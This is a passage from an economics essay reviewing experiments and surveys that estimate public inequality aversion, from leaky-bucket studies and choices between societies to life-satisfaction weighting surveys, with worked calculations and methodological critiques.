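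Suppose a student answers $600. The share that must arrive is then 0.6 = (1/10)^η, so η is ln(1/0.6) / ln 10, or 0.22. An answer of $800 gives an η of 0.10. For an η of 1, the student would have to accept a transfer that loses $900 of the $1,000.

Suppose the same student, asked about a person R with only twice P's income, says that $800 must arrive. That answer alone implies an η of 0.32. One way to combine the two answers is to take logarithms of the break-even condition, which gives −ln s = η · ln(R/P), where s is the share that must arrive and R/P is the ratio of the two incomes. If η is constant, plotting −ln s against ln(R/P) gives a straight line through the origin with slope η. The best-fitting line for this student has a slope of 0.23. That slope predicts tolerated leaks of 41 percent for the wide gap and 15 percent for the narrow one, while the student's answers were 40 and 20 percent.

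Amiel and colleagues fitted three kinds of welfare function to their students' answers. One had a constant η, one had the exponential weight e^(−kx), which depends on absolute gaps between incomes, and one used the Gini index. They could measure inequality aversion with some precision, and their estimates were substantially lower than the values economists typically use to measure inequality or design tax schedules.

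The Gini function generally fitted better than the other two. In a society of two people, mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini index equals three quarters of the poorer person's income plus one quarter of the richer person's. The poorer person's income counts three times as much, so at least a third of a transfer must arrive for welfare not to fall, whether the richer person has twice or ten times as much. The better fit may mean that the students' tolerance for leaks depended less on the size of the gap than a constant η implies. If so, the low estimates of η summarise answers that did not follow the isoelastic pattern very closely.

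### Seidl's objections

Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, argued that the design did not let the students perceive inequality as the Gini and Atkinson measures define it. Both measures require a complete list of incomes, and a student who knows only that R has ten times as much as P does not have one. This is a serious problem for the Gini function, because its weights depend on how many people rank between P and R. In a population of 10,000, the poorest person counts almost 20,000 times as much as the richest, but two neighbours in the ranking usually count almost equally. The problem is much smaller for η, because an additive function evaluates a transfer between P and R the same way whatever everyone else earns, so a student needs to know only the incomes of P and R.

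Seidl also objected that the experiment tried to measure aversion to inequality by forcing people to behave as if they liked it. For example, suppose R has $10,000, P has $1,000, and a $1,000 tax on R leaks away entirely. R now has nine times as much as P instead of ten, although P has gained nothing. Someone who cared only about inequality would approve of the tax however much leaked. A student who insists that at least $600 reach P is rejecting outcomes more equal than the starting point.

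Read this way, the objection holds only if the answers are judgements about inequality alone. But η describes how much total income a person would give up for greater equality, so it should be low for people who object strongly to waste. The question also makes a negative η impossible, since no more than $1,000 can reach P. A student who would prefer to move money from poor to rich still gets a value of at least zero, which raises the average. Seidl's criticism therefore weakens the comparison with the Gini function more than it weakens the low estimates of η.

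Amiel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Seidl later ran his own experiments, and in *Leaky bucket Paradoxes in income inequality perceptions*, Camacho Cuena, Neugebauer and Seidl (2004) reported a pattern of behaviour inconsistent with theory.

### When people know their own position

The students were judging transfers between other people, whereas voters usually know whether they would pay or receive. Beckman, Formby and Smith (2004), in *Efficiency, Equity and Democracy*, contrast the idea that redistribution happens because it raises social welfare with the economist Gordon Tullock's view that it happens mainly because the recipients want more money and have the political power to get it. If Tullock is right, people's support for a leaky transfer should depend on whether they would gain or lose from it.

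*Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (Beckman, Formby and colleagues, 2004) tested the leaky bucket under three conditions. Participants faced a purely individual risk, chose behind a veil of ignorance about their place in the distribution, or knew their place before choosing.

Choices under individual risk were slightly more risk-seeking than choices behind the veil. Beckman and colleagues conclude that economists make no serious error when they model inequality aversion as risk aversion, a practice that Gaspar and colleagues consider inappropriate. But participants behind the veil are still gambling with their own payoffs, so the similarity is not very surprising and does not answer the prioritarian objection to the veil. The participants also did not show the smooth risk aversion that an isoelastic function describes. They protected themselves against bad outcomes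 but sought the chance of very good ones.

Once participants knew their positions, they paid little attention to inefficiency. They also strongly disliked returns going to other people, whether richer or poorer than themselves. Richer American men were the least likely to support leaky transfers that reduced inequality. An η inferred from these choices would reflect participants' self-interest and resentment of other people's gains as well as their views about fairness.

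### Welfare weights in the United States

Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, moved the method from the classroom to the general population. They recruited 1,965 Americans in December 2021 and another 1,992 a year later. In the main version, participants chose how to change the payments of real strangers, whose annual after-tax incomes ranged from $8,000 to $500,000. Each participant saw six pairs of recipients, and every pair included the same recipient, who had an income of $70,000. The recipients started with $1,500 each, and the researchers promised to carry out one randomly chosen decision.

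In each decision, one option moved $500 from the richer recipient to the poorer one. The other took one amount from the richer recipient and gave a different amount to the poorer. Suppose a participant is indifferent when the second option takes $1,087.50 and delivers $912.50. That option takes $587.50 more from the richer recipient than the first and gives the poorer one $412.50 more. About 70 percent of the extra money arrives, so the participant values a dollar for the richer recipient about as much as 70 cents for the poorer. If their incomes are $70,000 and $35,000, η is ln(1/0.70) / ln 2, or about 0.51.

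This design avoids some weaknesses of earlier questionnaires. The options never mention the government, so doubts about officials or the effect of taxes on work should not influence the answers. In some options the poorer recipient gains more than the richer one loses, and a participant who rejects even those reveals a negative η, which researchers cannot detect with a leaky-bucket question.

On average, η was 0.34. At Okun's income ratio of nine, that means a tolerated leak of about 53 percent, close to his 60. Capozza and Srinivasan report that a recipient with twice the income gets 66 percent of the weight, apparently because they multiply the elasticity by a 100 percent rise in income. Their fitted curve gives 2^(−0.34), or 79 percent. Participants disagreed widely, with 65 percent giving more weight to the poor and 35 percent giving more to the rich. Capozza and Srinivasan suggest that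 some of the second group may be libertarians who want to undo the redistribution achieved by existing taxes.

The estimate of 0.34 pools eight versions of the experiment, and these gave very different results.

| Version | Estimated η |
|---|---|
| First wave: $70,000 recipient in every pair, richer person loses money | 0.37 |
| First wave: $70,000 recipient in every pair, both people gain money | 0.51 |
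| First wave: $500,000 recipient in every pair, richer person loses money | 0.10 |
| First wave: $500,000 recipient in every pair, both people gain money | 0.14 |
| Second wave: real payments, exact incomes shown | 0.53 |
| Second wave: hypothetical payments | 0.76 |
| Second wave: income brackets shown, participant unaffected | 0.07 |
| Second wave: income brackets shown, participant might receive a payment | 0.46 |

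The low η values with the $500,000 recipient are partly an artefact of the options offered. A participant who chose the most egalitarian option every time would get an η of 2.25 when the common recipient had $70,000, but only 0.57 when the common recipient had $500,000. Including the $500,000 version therefore lowers the pooled average. The difference between losses and gains probably reflects loss aversion, since the final payments were the same under both descriptions.

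Hypothetical payments raised the estimate from 0.53 to 0.76, so it is unlikely that Amiel and colleagues found low values just because their students had no real money to distribute. The estimate of 0.07 from participants who saw income brackets is more worrying. Like participants in the 0.53 version, they were impartial judges of payments to strangers and had nothing to gain. The difference Capozza and Srinivasan describe is that they saw brackets instead of exact incomes. If that is the cause, a small change in presentation can remove almost all of the measured aversion to inequality.

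Capozza and Srinivasan recommend an η of 0.3 to 0.6 for policy work. They calculate that an η of 1, which economists who study optimal taxes often use, gives weights 1.7 to 3.3 times as progressive as the public's. Their range reasonably summarizes the results from the versions with a $70,000 recipient, but it excludes the estimates of 0.07 and 0.76.

### Differences between richer and poorer respondents

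η was about 0.16 lower among participants with incomes above the median of $32,700 than among the rest, and about 0.24 lower among Republicans than among Democrats and independents. On average, Republicans still gave more weight to poorer recipients than to richer ones. Participants also favoured recipients with incomes similar to their own, and poorer participants did so more strongly.

Self-interest had a larger effect. When participants could take the place of the recipient in their own income bracket, η rose from 0.07 to 0.46. About half of American adults have incomes below $30,000, so most participants probably stood to gain from an egalitarian choice. Self-interest might have made a sample of rich people less egalitarian, as it did the richer men in the experiment by Beckman and colleagues.

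People likely to influence policy may also react differently to the leak itself. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with money at stake in which Ivy League MBA students chose more unequal earnings distributions than the average American does and were highly sensitive to the cost of redistribution. By contrast, Capozza and Srinivasan cite evidence that efficiency is not an important influence on the general public's decisions about redistribution.

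That contrast is a problem for the method because it identifies η by finding the leak at which a person changes their mind. Someone who supports every transfer, or opposes every transfer, has no such point, so the researcher can only assign the highest or lowest value that the options allow. About 15 percent of Capozza and Srinivasan's participants made choices implying the most extreme weights in either direction. The framing of the question also dramatically changed the survey estimates in Pirttilä and Uusitalo's *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007).

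### From one income gap to all of them

A bucket experiment can show how much a respondent would take from one identified person to give a certain amount to another, but not why. The respondent may believe that the poorer person benefits more from a dollar, that benefits to poorer people matter more, or that the rich did not earn their money fairly. Capozza and Srinivasan want their weights to capture all such reasons, which is useful for evaluating a tax reform but makes γ hard to recover. If η is 0.34 and the elasticity of marginal utility η_u is 0.5, the formula η = η_u + γ(1−η_u) gives a γ of −0.32. Taken literally, this would mean that the public cares less about a unit of well-being when it goes to someone worse off. More likely, η_u is lower than 0.5 or many respondents were not reasoning about well-being at all.

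The experiments also provide little support for using one η at every income gap. In Capozza and Srinivasan's data, many answers for all six income pairs cluster at a relative weight of about 0.9. A participant who always gives that answer has an η of 0.05 for incomes of $8,000 and $70,000, but about 0.3 for incomes of $70,000 and $100,000. Fitting a single η to all the answers averages over this difference.

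The available options can make η appear to fall as the income gap widens, even when it is constant. For incomes of $8,000 and $70,000, the most egalitarian answer available implies an η of 1.7. For $70,000 and $100,000, it implies about 10. Someone with a constant η of 3 would be capped at 1.7 for the first pair, and so would appear to care less about large inequalities than about small ones. A good test of whether η is constant would need extreme enough options for every pair, including some in which nearly all the money is lost.

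A planned experiment could answer some of these questions. Capozza and Srinivasan (2025), in a plan also titled *Who Should Get Money?*, propose to ask 2,000 Americans whether they would carry out a transfer or leave two people's payments alone. When a participant is indifferent, the poorer person's gain divided by the richer person's loss gives the weight directly. For example, if the richer person loses $700 and the poorer one gains $300, a dollar for the richer person is worth 0.43 times as much as a dollar for the poorer one. Half the participants will start with that transfer and half with one in which the richer person loses $300 and the poorer one gains $700, to measure how much the opening question influences the answers. The same people will repeat the task four weeks later. The registry entry, *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2* (2025), listed the experiment as still in development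 in August 2025. The main outcome is again a single exponent for each participant.

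## Surveys that ask people to choose between societies

A leaky-bucket question describes a transfer between two people or groups. Other surveys describe two societies, one with a higher average income and one with smaller gaps between rich and poor, and ask respondents which they prefer. These surveys describe no explicit transfer, but Del Campo and colleagues point out that the choice implies a leaky one, because moving from the richer society to the more equal one lowers total income. A respondent's choice shows whether they accept that loss, and so whether their η is above or below a certain value.

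The median η in these surveys is usually 2 or more, far above the values from bucket experiments. It is less clear what this η measures, because in some of the surveys the respondent or a family member might end up anywhere in the chosen society. Respondents might then choose a more equal society because they fear being poor themselves, rather than because they are concerned for the poor, and their answers would be the same.

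### From a pair of societies to a value of η

Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2019), in *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health*, invited 17,000 residents of Ontario, Canada, to take a survey. About 12 percent did so, and 671 of them answered a question about income. They had to imagine a country whose citizens are identical except for their incomes, with a fifth of the population at each of five levels. The government must choose between two policies. Policy A produces the incomes that Canadian households actually had in 2010, after taxes and benefits. Policy B raises the average by 10 percent but widens the gaps. One version looked like this:

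| Income group | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $14,600 | $12,200 |
| Second fifth | $32,700 | $30,700 |
| Middle fifth | $49,700 | $49,700 |
| Fourth fifth | $73,500 | $75,500 |
| Richest fifth | $135,500 | $168,500 |
| Average | $61,200 | $67,320 |

At η = 1, the ranking depends on the product of the five incomes. The poorest fifth has 0.836 times as much under B as under A, the second fifth 0.939 times, the fourth 1.027 times and the richest 1.244 times. The product of these ratios is 1.002, so an observer with η = 1 is almost indifferent. At η = 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent is about $54,200 under A and $57,000 under B, so B is better. At η = 2, it is about $35,700 under A and $32,500 under B, so A is better. A respondent who chooses A therefore has an η above 1.

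One choice between two policies gives only an upper or lower limit on a person's η. Hurley and colleagues wrote five versions of Policy B, each meant to make people with a particular η indifferent between it and Policy A, and gave each respondent one version at random. When the versions are ordered by η, the median lies between the η of the last version in which a majority prefers A and that of the first in which a majority prefers B.

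| Intended η | η at which the incomes shown are equally good | Change for poorest fifth under B | Change for richest fifth under B | Respondents choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −$2,400 | +$33,000 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −$700 | +$31,200 | 68% |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | −$400 | +$31,000 | 68% |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | −$200 | +$30,800 | 53% |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | −$50 | +$30,600 | 65% |

The values in the second column are calculated from the printed incomes with the isoelastic formula, and the last three are lower than Hurley and colleagues intended. Hurley and colleagues conclude that the median η is slightly above 3. But a majority chose A in every version, so the printed incomes imply only that the median is above about 2.8, with no upper limit.

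They also estimated a single η for the whole sample, assuming that the probability of choosing A rises smoothly with its advantage in social welfare. The best fit was 3.27, with a standard error of 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 4.9). An observer with η = 3.27 would give up 56 percent of Canadian household income for perfect equality. A different way of fitting the same answers gave an η of 4.4.

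Neither figure describes a typical respondent very well. The share choosing the unequal policy was 27 percent in the version with a switching value of 1 and 35 percent in the version with a switching value of 2.8. Taken at face value, these answers put about a quarter of the sample below 1, almost two thirds above 2.8 and only 7 percent in between. Each version had only about 130 respondents, so the percentages could be off by about eight points either way, but changing the poorest group's loss from $2,400 to $50 clearly had little effect on the answers. Income, sex, age and education did not explain the choices. The respondents were mostly older men, with an average age of almost 60, though reweighting the answers to match Ontario's population hardly changed the estimate.

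In the last version, two thirds of respondents turned down $30,600 for each person in the richest fifth to save $50 for each person in the poorest. Some of their written explanations suggest that the $50 was not the reason. Of those who chose A and explained why, 35 percent wrote about inequality in general and 29 percent about the worst off. One called the other policy "basically a gift to the Inc5 group", meaning the richest fifth. Under an isoelastic function, any gain is an improvement if nobody loses, however high η is. No value of η can therefore describe someone who would refuse the $30,600 even if the poorest lost nothing. The survey could not identify such people because the poorest lose something in every version.

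### A formula for smooth distributions

Economists often assume that incomes are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the average income is μ and the logarithms have variance σ², the equally distributed equivalent is μ·e^(−ησ²/2). Two societies A and B are then equally good when

η = 2·ln(μ_B/μ_A) / (σ_B² − σ_A²).

For example, a respondent who is indifferent when B is 10 percent richer and its variance is 0.1 higher has an η of 1.9. If they accept the same rise in variance only when B is 20 percent richer, η is 3.6.

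Pirttilä and Uusitalo used a version of this formula in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*. They mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finns, and 45 percent replied. One question described two possible outcomes of national wage negotiations. In the first, a low earner gets €1,570 a month, an average earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480, which is close to the real Finnish distribution. In the second, wages are higher on average but more unequal. In the version intended to test η = 1, they are €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190. In that version, 66 percent of respondents chose the more equal wages, compared with 58 percent in the version for η = 3. At most 19 percent chose the more unequal wages in any version. The rest could not say.

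Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that the median η is above 3. However, their questionnaire raises the median wage by 10 percent, whereas the formula assumes a 10 percent rise in the mean. In a lognormal distribution, greater inequality pushes the mean further above the median, so the unequal option is more generous than they intended, and the true switching values are about 1 higher than the labels (about 2 for the version labelled η = 1, and almost 4 for the version labelled η = 3). The Finnish median is therefore higher than reported, provided that the answers reflect views about inequality. Respondents knew roughly where they stood in the Finnish wage distribution, so some may have chosen the option that paid them more.

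### When the chooser might land anywhere

Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, had respondents choose for an imagined grandchild. This makes a respondent's own salary matter less, because nobody knows where in the income distribution the grandchild will be. According to Hurley and colleagues, the median value was between 2 and 3.

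The grandchild removes one kind of self-interest but introduces another. Suppose half the people in society A have 20,000 and half have 30,000, while in society B half have 16,000 and half have 48,000. An impartial observer with η = 2 is indifferent between the two, because both have an equally distributed equivalent of 24,000. A grandparent who cares only about the grandchild, who has an equal chance of either income, is also indifferent if the grandparent's relative risk aversion (the elasticity of marginal utility that explains their choices among gambles) is 2. The grandparent's expected utility is proportional to −(1/20,000 + 1/30,000) in A and −(1/16,000 + 1/48,000) in B, which are equal.

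With n equally likely positions, expected utility is the isoelastic sum divided by n, with risk aversion in place of η, so the two rank every pair of societies the same way. Questions of this kind therefore cannot distinguish a grandparent who fears for the grandchild from one who wants to help the poor, however many are asked. A prioritarian has reason to distinguish them, though someone who accepts Harsanyi's veil of ignorance does not.

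Johansson-Stenman and colleagues also found that respondents cared a good deal about relative income, which changes the shape of the welfare function. Suppose each person's well-being is ln y − β·ln ȳ, where y is their own income, ȳ is the average and β measures how much they mind other people being rich. A small gain to one person adds 1/y per dollar to total well-being, but it also raises the average, which reduces total well-being by β/ȳ per dollar. Total well-being therefore falls whenever the person who gains has more than ȳ/β. If β is 0.5, this applies to everyone with more than twice the average income. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues similarly conclude from their own estimates that extra income can reduce social welfare even when the recipient is not extremely rich.

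That would explain the answers to the $50 question in Ontario. The richest fifth there already has 2.2 times the average income, so an observer with β = 0.5 rejects the extra $30,600 even if it costs the poorest nothing. An analyst who assumes an isoelastic function will infer a very high η from the same refusal.

### Lotteries and a taste for equality

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, tried to separate the two motives by having Swedish students choose between lotteries and between imagined societies. A lottery over incomes within a given society involves risk but leaves inequality unchanged, while a choice between societies in which one's own income is certain involves inequality but no risk. Someone who prefers a certain 30,000 in an equal society to a certain 33,000 in an unequal one is giving up 3,000 for less inequality,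 and risk aversion cannot explain the choice because both incomes are certain.

Median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Most participants were also willing to pay something to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality.

Carlsson and colleagues present this range of 2 to 3 as a measure of risk aversion that economists often take to reflect inequality aversion, but later papers often cite it as an estimate of inequality aversion itself. The separate measure of inequality aversion that Carlsson and colleagues report is not η either. A person might pay to live in an equal society because they expect less crime there or dislike being surrounded by luxury. Those are benefits to that person, so they belong in the measure of individual well-being, before any weighting. In 2021, Bergolo, Burdin and colleagues, in *Dissecting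 Inequality-Averse Preferences*, still saw no consensus about why individuals dislike inequality.

A utilitarian who measures well-being by choices among gambles can use the 2 to 3 directly as η, but risk aversion that high makes it very hard for a prioritarian to recover γ from choices about income. If η_u is above 1 and c₀ again marks zero well-being, differentiating the prioritarian weight gives

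η = η_u + γ(η_u − 1) / [(c/c₀)^(η_u−1) − 1].

With η_u = 2.5, each unit of γ adds only about 0.05 to η for a person with ten times c₀. At that level, η is 2.5 for a strict utilitarian and 2.6 for a prioritarian with γ = 2, a difference far smaller than the margin of error in the Ontario survey. For a person with only twice c₀, each unit of γ adds 0.8. Researchers who want to measure priority for the worse off would therefore have to ask about people close to c₀.

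### Comparing risk, inequality and time in the same people

In the standard model that economists use to discount the future costs of climate change, one parameter covers aversion to risk, to inequality between people alive today and to inequality between generations. A low income therefore gets the same extra weight whether it belongs to someone in a poorer country, to oneself after bad luck or to a person in an earlier generation. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, tested this assumption by asking more than 3,000 people about all three. (Giles Atkinson, one of the authors, is not the Anthony Atkinson who devised the index.)

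People's attitudes to risk, inequality and time were only weakly correlated, so a respondent who avoided gambles was not much more likely than others to object to inequality. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that evidence about risk or inequality may be a poor guide to how much weight to give future generations. The result is also evidence against using a person's risk aversion as a stand-in for their η.

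The correlation may be weak partly because the answers are noisy. If two attitudes have a true correlation of 0.8, but half the variation in each measure is random error, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. Beckman and colleagues found that choices under individual risk and choices behind a veil of ignorance were similar on average. This is compatible with a weak correlation if the people who are cautious with their own money are not those who object most to inequality.

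Hurley and colleagues took a more direct approach. They wanted judgements about a society to which respondents did not belong and never would, so that neither risk nor salary would influence the choice. But the wording of the question does not rule out that the respondent will live there, and the incomes are Canada's own. A few people who chose the unequal policy explained that they considered themselves part of Canada's higher income groups. None of those who said they chose the equal policy to help the poorest groups mentioned their own position, but a respondent who imagined being poor without saying so would have given the same answer. Even so, the Ontario survey comes closest of all these surveys to measuring an impartial η. Its estimate is no lower than those from the surveys where risk plays a part, so risk aversion alone cannot account for the high values.

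### Whether the answers fit the formula

All these estimates assume that respondents judge societies by an isoelastic function. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested more basic assumptions on a representative sample of 1,028 people in France. Respondents compared pairs of income distributions in an imaginary society of clones and said which was more unequal. They did not belong to the society themselves, and the distributions being compared had the same total income, so the comparisons involved neither risk nor efficiency.

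Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the person with 5 gives 1 to the person with 2. The incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6. This transfer raises welfare under every isoelastic function with a positive η, and it lowers the Gini index. Respondents agreed in only 38 percent of cases that transfers of this kind reduce inequality. One possible reason is that the poorest person gets nothing and falls further behind the second poorest, while the richest gives nothing. Agreement rose to 62 percent when everyone richer than the donor also gave and everyone poorer than the recipient also received, as when the four incomes become 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Some respondents had misunderstood the task, but even among those who passed four comprehension tests, agreement was only 52 percent for the simple transfer, compared with 67 percent for the shared one.

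Aymeric and Magdalou asked about inequality, not about which society is better, so these answers do not show that people would oppose the simple transfer. A prioritarian can approve of helping the person with 2 without claiming that society as a whole has become more equal. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who infers η from judgements of inequality, because no additive function, whatever its η, can rank the shared transfers as improvements but not the simple ones.

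Aymeric and Magdalou then fitted two kinds of function to each person's answers. One was the utilitarian form behind the Atkinson index. The other was an extended Gini function, which gives the person ranked i-th from the bottom among n people the weight

((n−i+1)/n)^δ − ((n−i)/n)^δ.

With δ = 1 everyone counts equally, and with δ = 2 the function is the ordinary Gini function, which weights four people in the ratio 7:5:3:1 from poorest to richest. The extended Gini function fitted better for 70 percent of respondents, in line with what Amiel and colleagues found among students. The median δ was always very close to 2, while the median parameter of the utilitarian function changed with the estimation method.

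Among people who passed the comprehension tests, more than 80 percent had fitted curves that bent in the direction the principle of transfers requires. But when Aymeric and Magdalou estimated the weight at each rank separately, instead of fitting a smooth curve, only 10 to 36 percent of people had weights consistent with the principle. A one-parameter curve averages over a person's objections to particular transfers, so someone who regularly rejects transfers in the middle of the distribution can still have an ordinary estimate of η.

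The median respondent is also a poor guide to individuals. The Gini function matches the median almost perfectly but describes most people's answers poorly. For example, three respondents with δ of 0.8, 2 and 6 have a median δ of 2, but in a society of four they give the poorest person 21, 44 and 82 percent of the total weight.

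## Surveys about health and well-being instead of income

Surveys about income measure η, which combines the falling value of extra money with any priority for the worse off. Surveys about well-being come closer to measuring γ, because respondents compare how much the same improvement in a person's life matters when that person is badly off and when they are well off.

Published values range from about 0.5 for life satisfaction to more than 10 for years of healthy life. Much of that variation comes from the units researchers use to measure well-being.

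### Rating improvements in life satisfaction

Layard and Oparina (2026), two economists at the London School of Economics, made the most direct attempt in *What is the public's social welfare function?*. In August 2025 they surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. Respondents first rated their satisfaction with their own lives from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). They then read how the country's answers are distributed and that public budgets are limited. Finally, they rated how important it is to help someone move up one point from different starting levels.

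Layard and Oparina fixed the importance of a move from 2 to 3 in well-being at 100. They started at 2 because only about 1 percent of people in the UK score lower, which makes such lives hard to imagine. Respondents then rated the importance of each of the seven higher steps from 0 to 100. The last two columns below are calculations for comparison.

| Step | Median rating | Isoelastic weight, γ = 0.48 | Weight that falls 10% per point |
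|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 | 82 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 | 74 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 | 67 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 | 54 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The medians for the steps that start at 3 and 9 give a γ of ln(83/49) / ln(9/3), or 0.48. Layard and Oparina also get 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013, from a median regression of the logarithms of all the individual ratings. With γ near 0.5, social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's satisfaction scores. A regression based on means gives a higher γ, 0.62, because a minority of respondents are much more averse to inequality than the rest.

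The isoelastic curve falls too quickly at the bottom of the scale to fit the medians. The medians for starting levels of 3 and 5 imply a γ of 0.28, and those for 5 and 9 imply 0.65. An exponential weight, the kind Lumer recommends, fits the medians more closely, though his curve is much steeper than the one that fits here.

Layard and Oparina show how the weights could change a decision. Suppose two policies cost the same. The first raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the second raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second is better if every point counts equally. If the weights are 100 for the first group and 50 for the second, the first policy is better, with a weighted total of 100,000 against 75,000. Under the isoelastic formula, the ranking reverses at a γ of 0.29. The survey's overall estimate is well above 0.29, and the first policy is better at that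 value.

Some groups of respondents are on the other side.

| Group | γ from medians | γ from means |
|---|---|---|
| Own satisfaction 7 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Own satisfaction 10 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Aged 55 or over | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Women | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Household income of £60,000 or more | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Household income below £20,000 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
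| Questions made complete sense | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Questions made no sense at all | −0.10 | −0.01 |

The last two rows show the largest difference. About a fifth of respondents said that the questions made no sense at all, and these people tended to give every step the same rating. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. They are probably right, but a convinced utilitarian would also rate every step the same, and might well see no sense in asking which of several equal improvements matters more. Dropping everyone with a low comprehension score could therefore exclude some sincere utilitarians as well as confused respondents.

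Comprehension may also explain some of the other differences. People with more education found the questions clearer, which may partly explain why richer respondents appear more averse to inequality. In Capozza and Srinivasan's survey about money, by contrast, richer participants were less averse. The difference between young and old is not statistically significant when Layard and Oparina use means.

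### What a point on the scale is worth

These estimates measure γ only if the scale is cardinal, meaning that each one-point step represents the same gain in well-being. If well-being instead rises with the square root of the score, a step from 2 to 3 is a much bigger improvement than one from 9 to 10, and a utilitarian would rate the steps almost exactly as the median respondent did. Surveys about income have the same problem with the elasticity of marginal utility. If the elasticity of marginal well-being with respect to the score is a, the survey measures a + γ(1−a). A measured value of 0.48 then implies a γ of 0.31 if a is 0.25, and about zero if a is 0.5, as in the square-root case.

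Layard and Oparina cite two findings in support of equal steps. When people answer the satisfaction question twice, their answers differ by about the same amount at every point on the scale. People also give similar answers when they mark a continuous line instead of choosing a whole number. Both findings suggest that people space the numbers evenly when they describe their lives. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* that a scale can be even in this perceptual sense without each step having the same value to the person.

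The estimate of γ also depends on which score counts as zero well-being. Layard and Oparina's formula uses a score of 0. Cooper and colleagues mention an earlier survey, by Tessa Peasgood and others, whose participants rated death as about equivalent to a life at 2. If zero well-being is at 2, a score of 3 is one point above zero and a score of 9 is seven points above it, so the same two medians imply a γ of 0.27 instead of 0.48.

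A respondent who rates a step 50 out of 100 may only mean that it is moderately important. Layard and Oparina treat the rating as a willingness to trade two such improvements for one move from 2 to 3, but respondents never had to make that trade. The scale also ends at 100, so respondents could not rate any improvement above the one from 2 to 3. Someone who cares only about the worst off would rate the higher steps at zero, but Layard and Oparina drop the 353 ratings of zero because zero has no logarithm. They report that including these ratings lowers the estimate to 0.42, so few of the zeros can have come from strong egalitarians.

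Life satisfaction may not capture everything that makes a life go well, either. Benjamin, Cooper and Heffetz (Kristen Cooper, not the Cooper cited above) find that people value improvements in their family's well-being, financial security and health more than improvements in life satisfaction. A respondent who thinks that low scores usually go with illness or debt may be giving weight to the illness or debt.

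### Gambling with other people's satisfaction

Cooper and colleagues asked people to choose between policies. In April 2025 they recruited 300 UK adults and described five imaginary people to them, including their jobs, relationships and physical fitness. Participants' median ratings of the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then took the role of a policymaker and compared two policies involving three of the lives. One policy would give everybody the middle life, such as the one rated 4. The other would give most people the better life, rated 6, and the rest the worse one, rated 2.

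The share left with the worse life started at one half. Each time the participant refused, it fell, first to one in five, then to one in ten, one in a hundred and so on, down to one in a million. If someone refuses at one in five and accepts at one in ten, Cooper and colleagues place the point of indifference between the two, at a share p of about 0.14. At that point, p times the loss from falling to the worse life equals (1−p) times the gain from rising to the better one, so the loss counts (1−p)/p, or about 6.1, times as much as the gain. This was the median answer for each of the three comparisons that did not involve death. On average across those comparisons, 87 percent of participants were averse to inequality.

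If the median participant's average ratio of 4 applies at every level, moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 4 times as much as a move from 4 to 6, 16 times as much as a move from 6 to 8, and 64 times as much as a move from 8 to 10. Layard and Oparina compare the two surveys on this last pair of moves. The final column is calculated from the isoelastic formula.

| Source | Value of a move from 8 to 10, if 2 to 4 is worth 100 | Matching γ |
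|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina, median ratings | 54 | 0.5 |
| Cooper and colleagues, corrected for small probabilities | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Cooper and colleagues, alternative average | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Cooper and colleagues, median ratio | 1.6 | 3.5 |

The equally distributed equivalent also shows the gap. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45, but Cooper and colleagues calculate that society would be no worse off if everyone scored 6.53 or 5.69, depending on how the survey answers are combined. With a γ of 0.48 and roughly the same distribution, the equivalent is only about 0.1 below the average.

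The gambles probably exaggerate aversion to inequality. People tend to give too much weight to very small probabilities, so they may refuse a policy that harms one person in a thousand as if it harmed far more. When Cooper and colleagues apply a standard correction, the gap between average satisfaction and its equivalent shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.74 points, but they had to extend the correction to probabilities far smaller than those it was tested on. The steps between the odds are also wide. An impartial utilitarian who believes in the scale is indifferent when the share is one half, yet anyone who refuses at that point counts as averse to inequality.

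Cooper and colleagues told participants that the policy would affect them too, without saying whether they would win or lose. But fear for themselves can't fully explain participants' aversion to inequality. The same people also considered medical gambles that put only their own lives at stake, and at the median, a loss counted 2.2 times as much as a gain. Three quarters were at least as averse to inequality in society as to risk in their own lives. A prioritarian might attribute the difference to γ. It could also reflect caution about gambling with other people's lives without knowing what they would choose, a possibility Cooper and colleagues raise.

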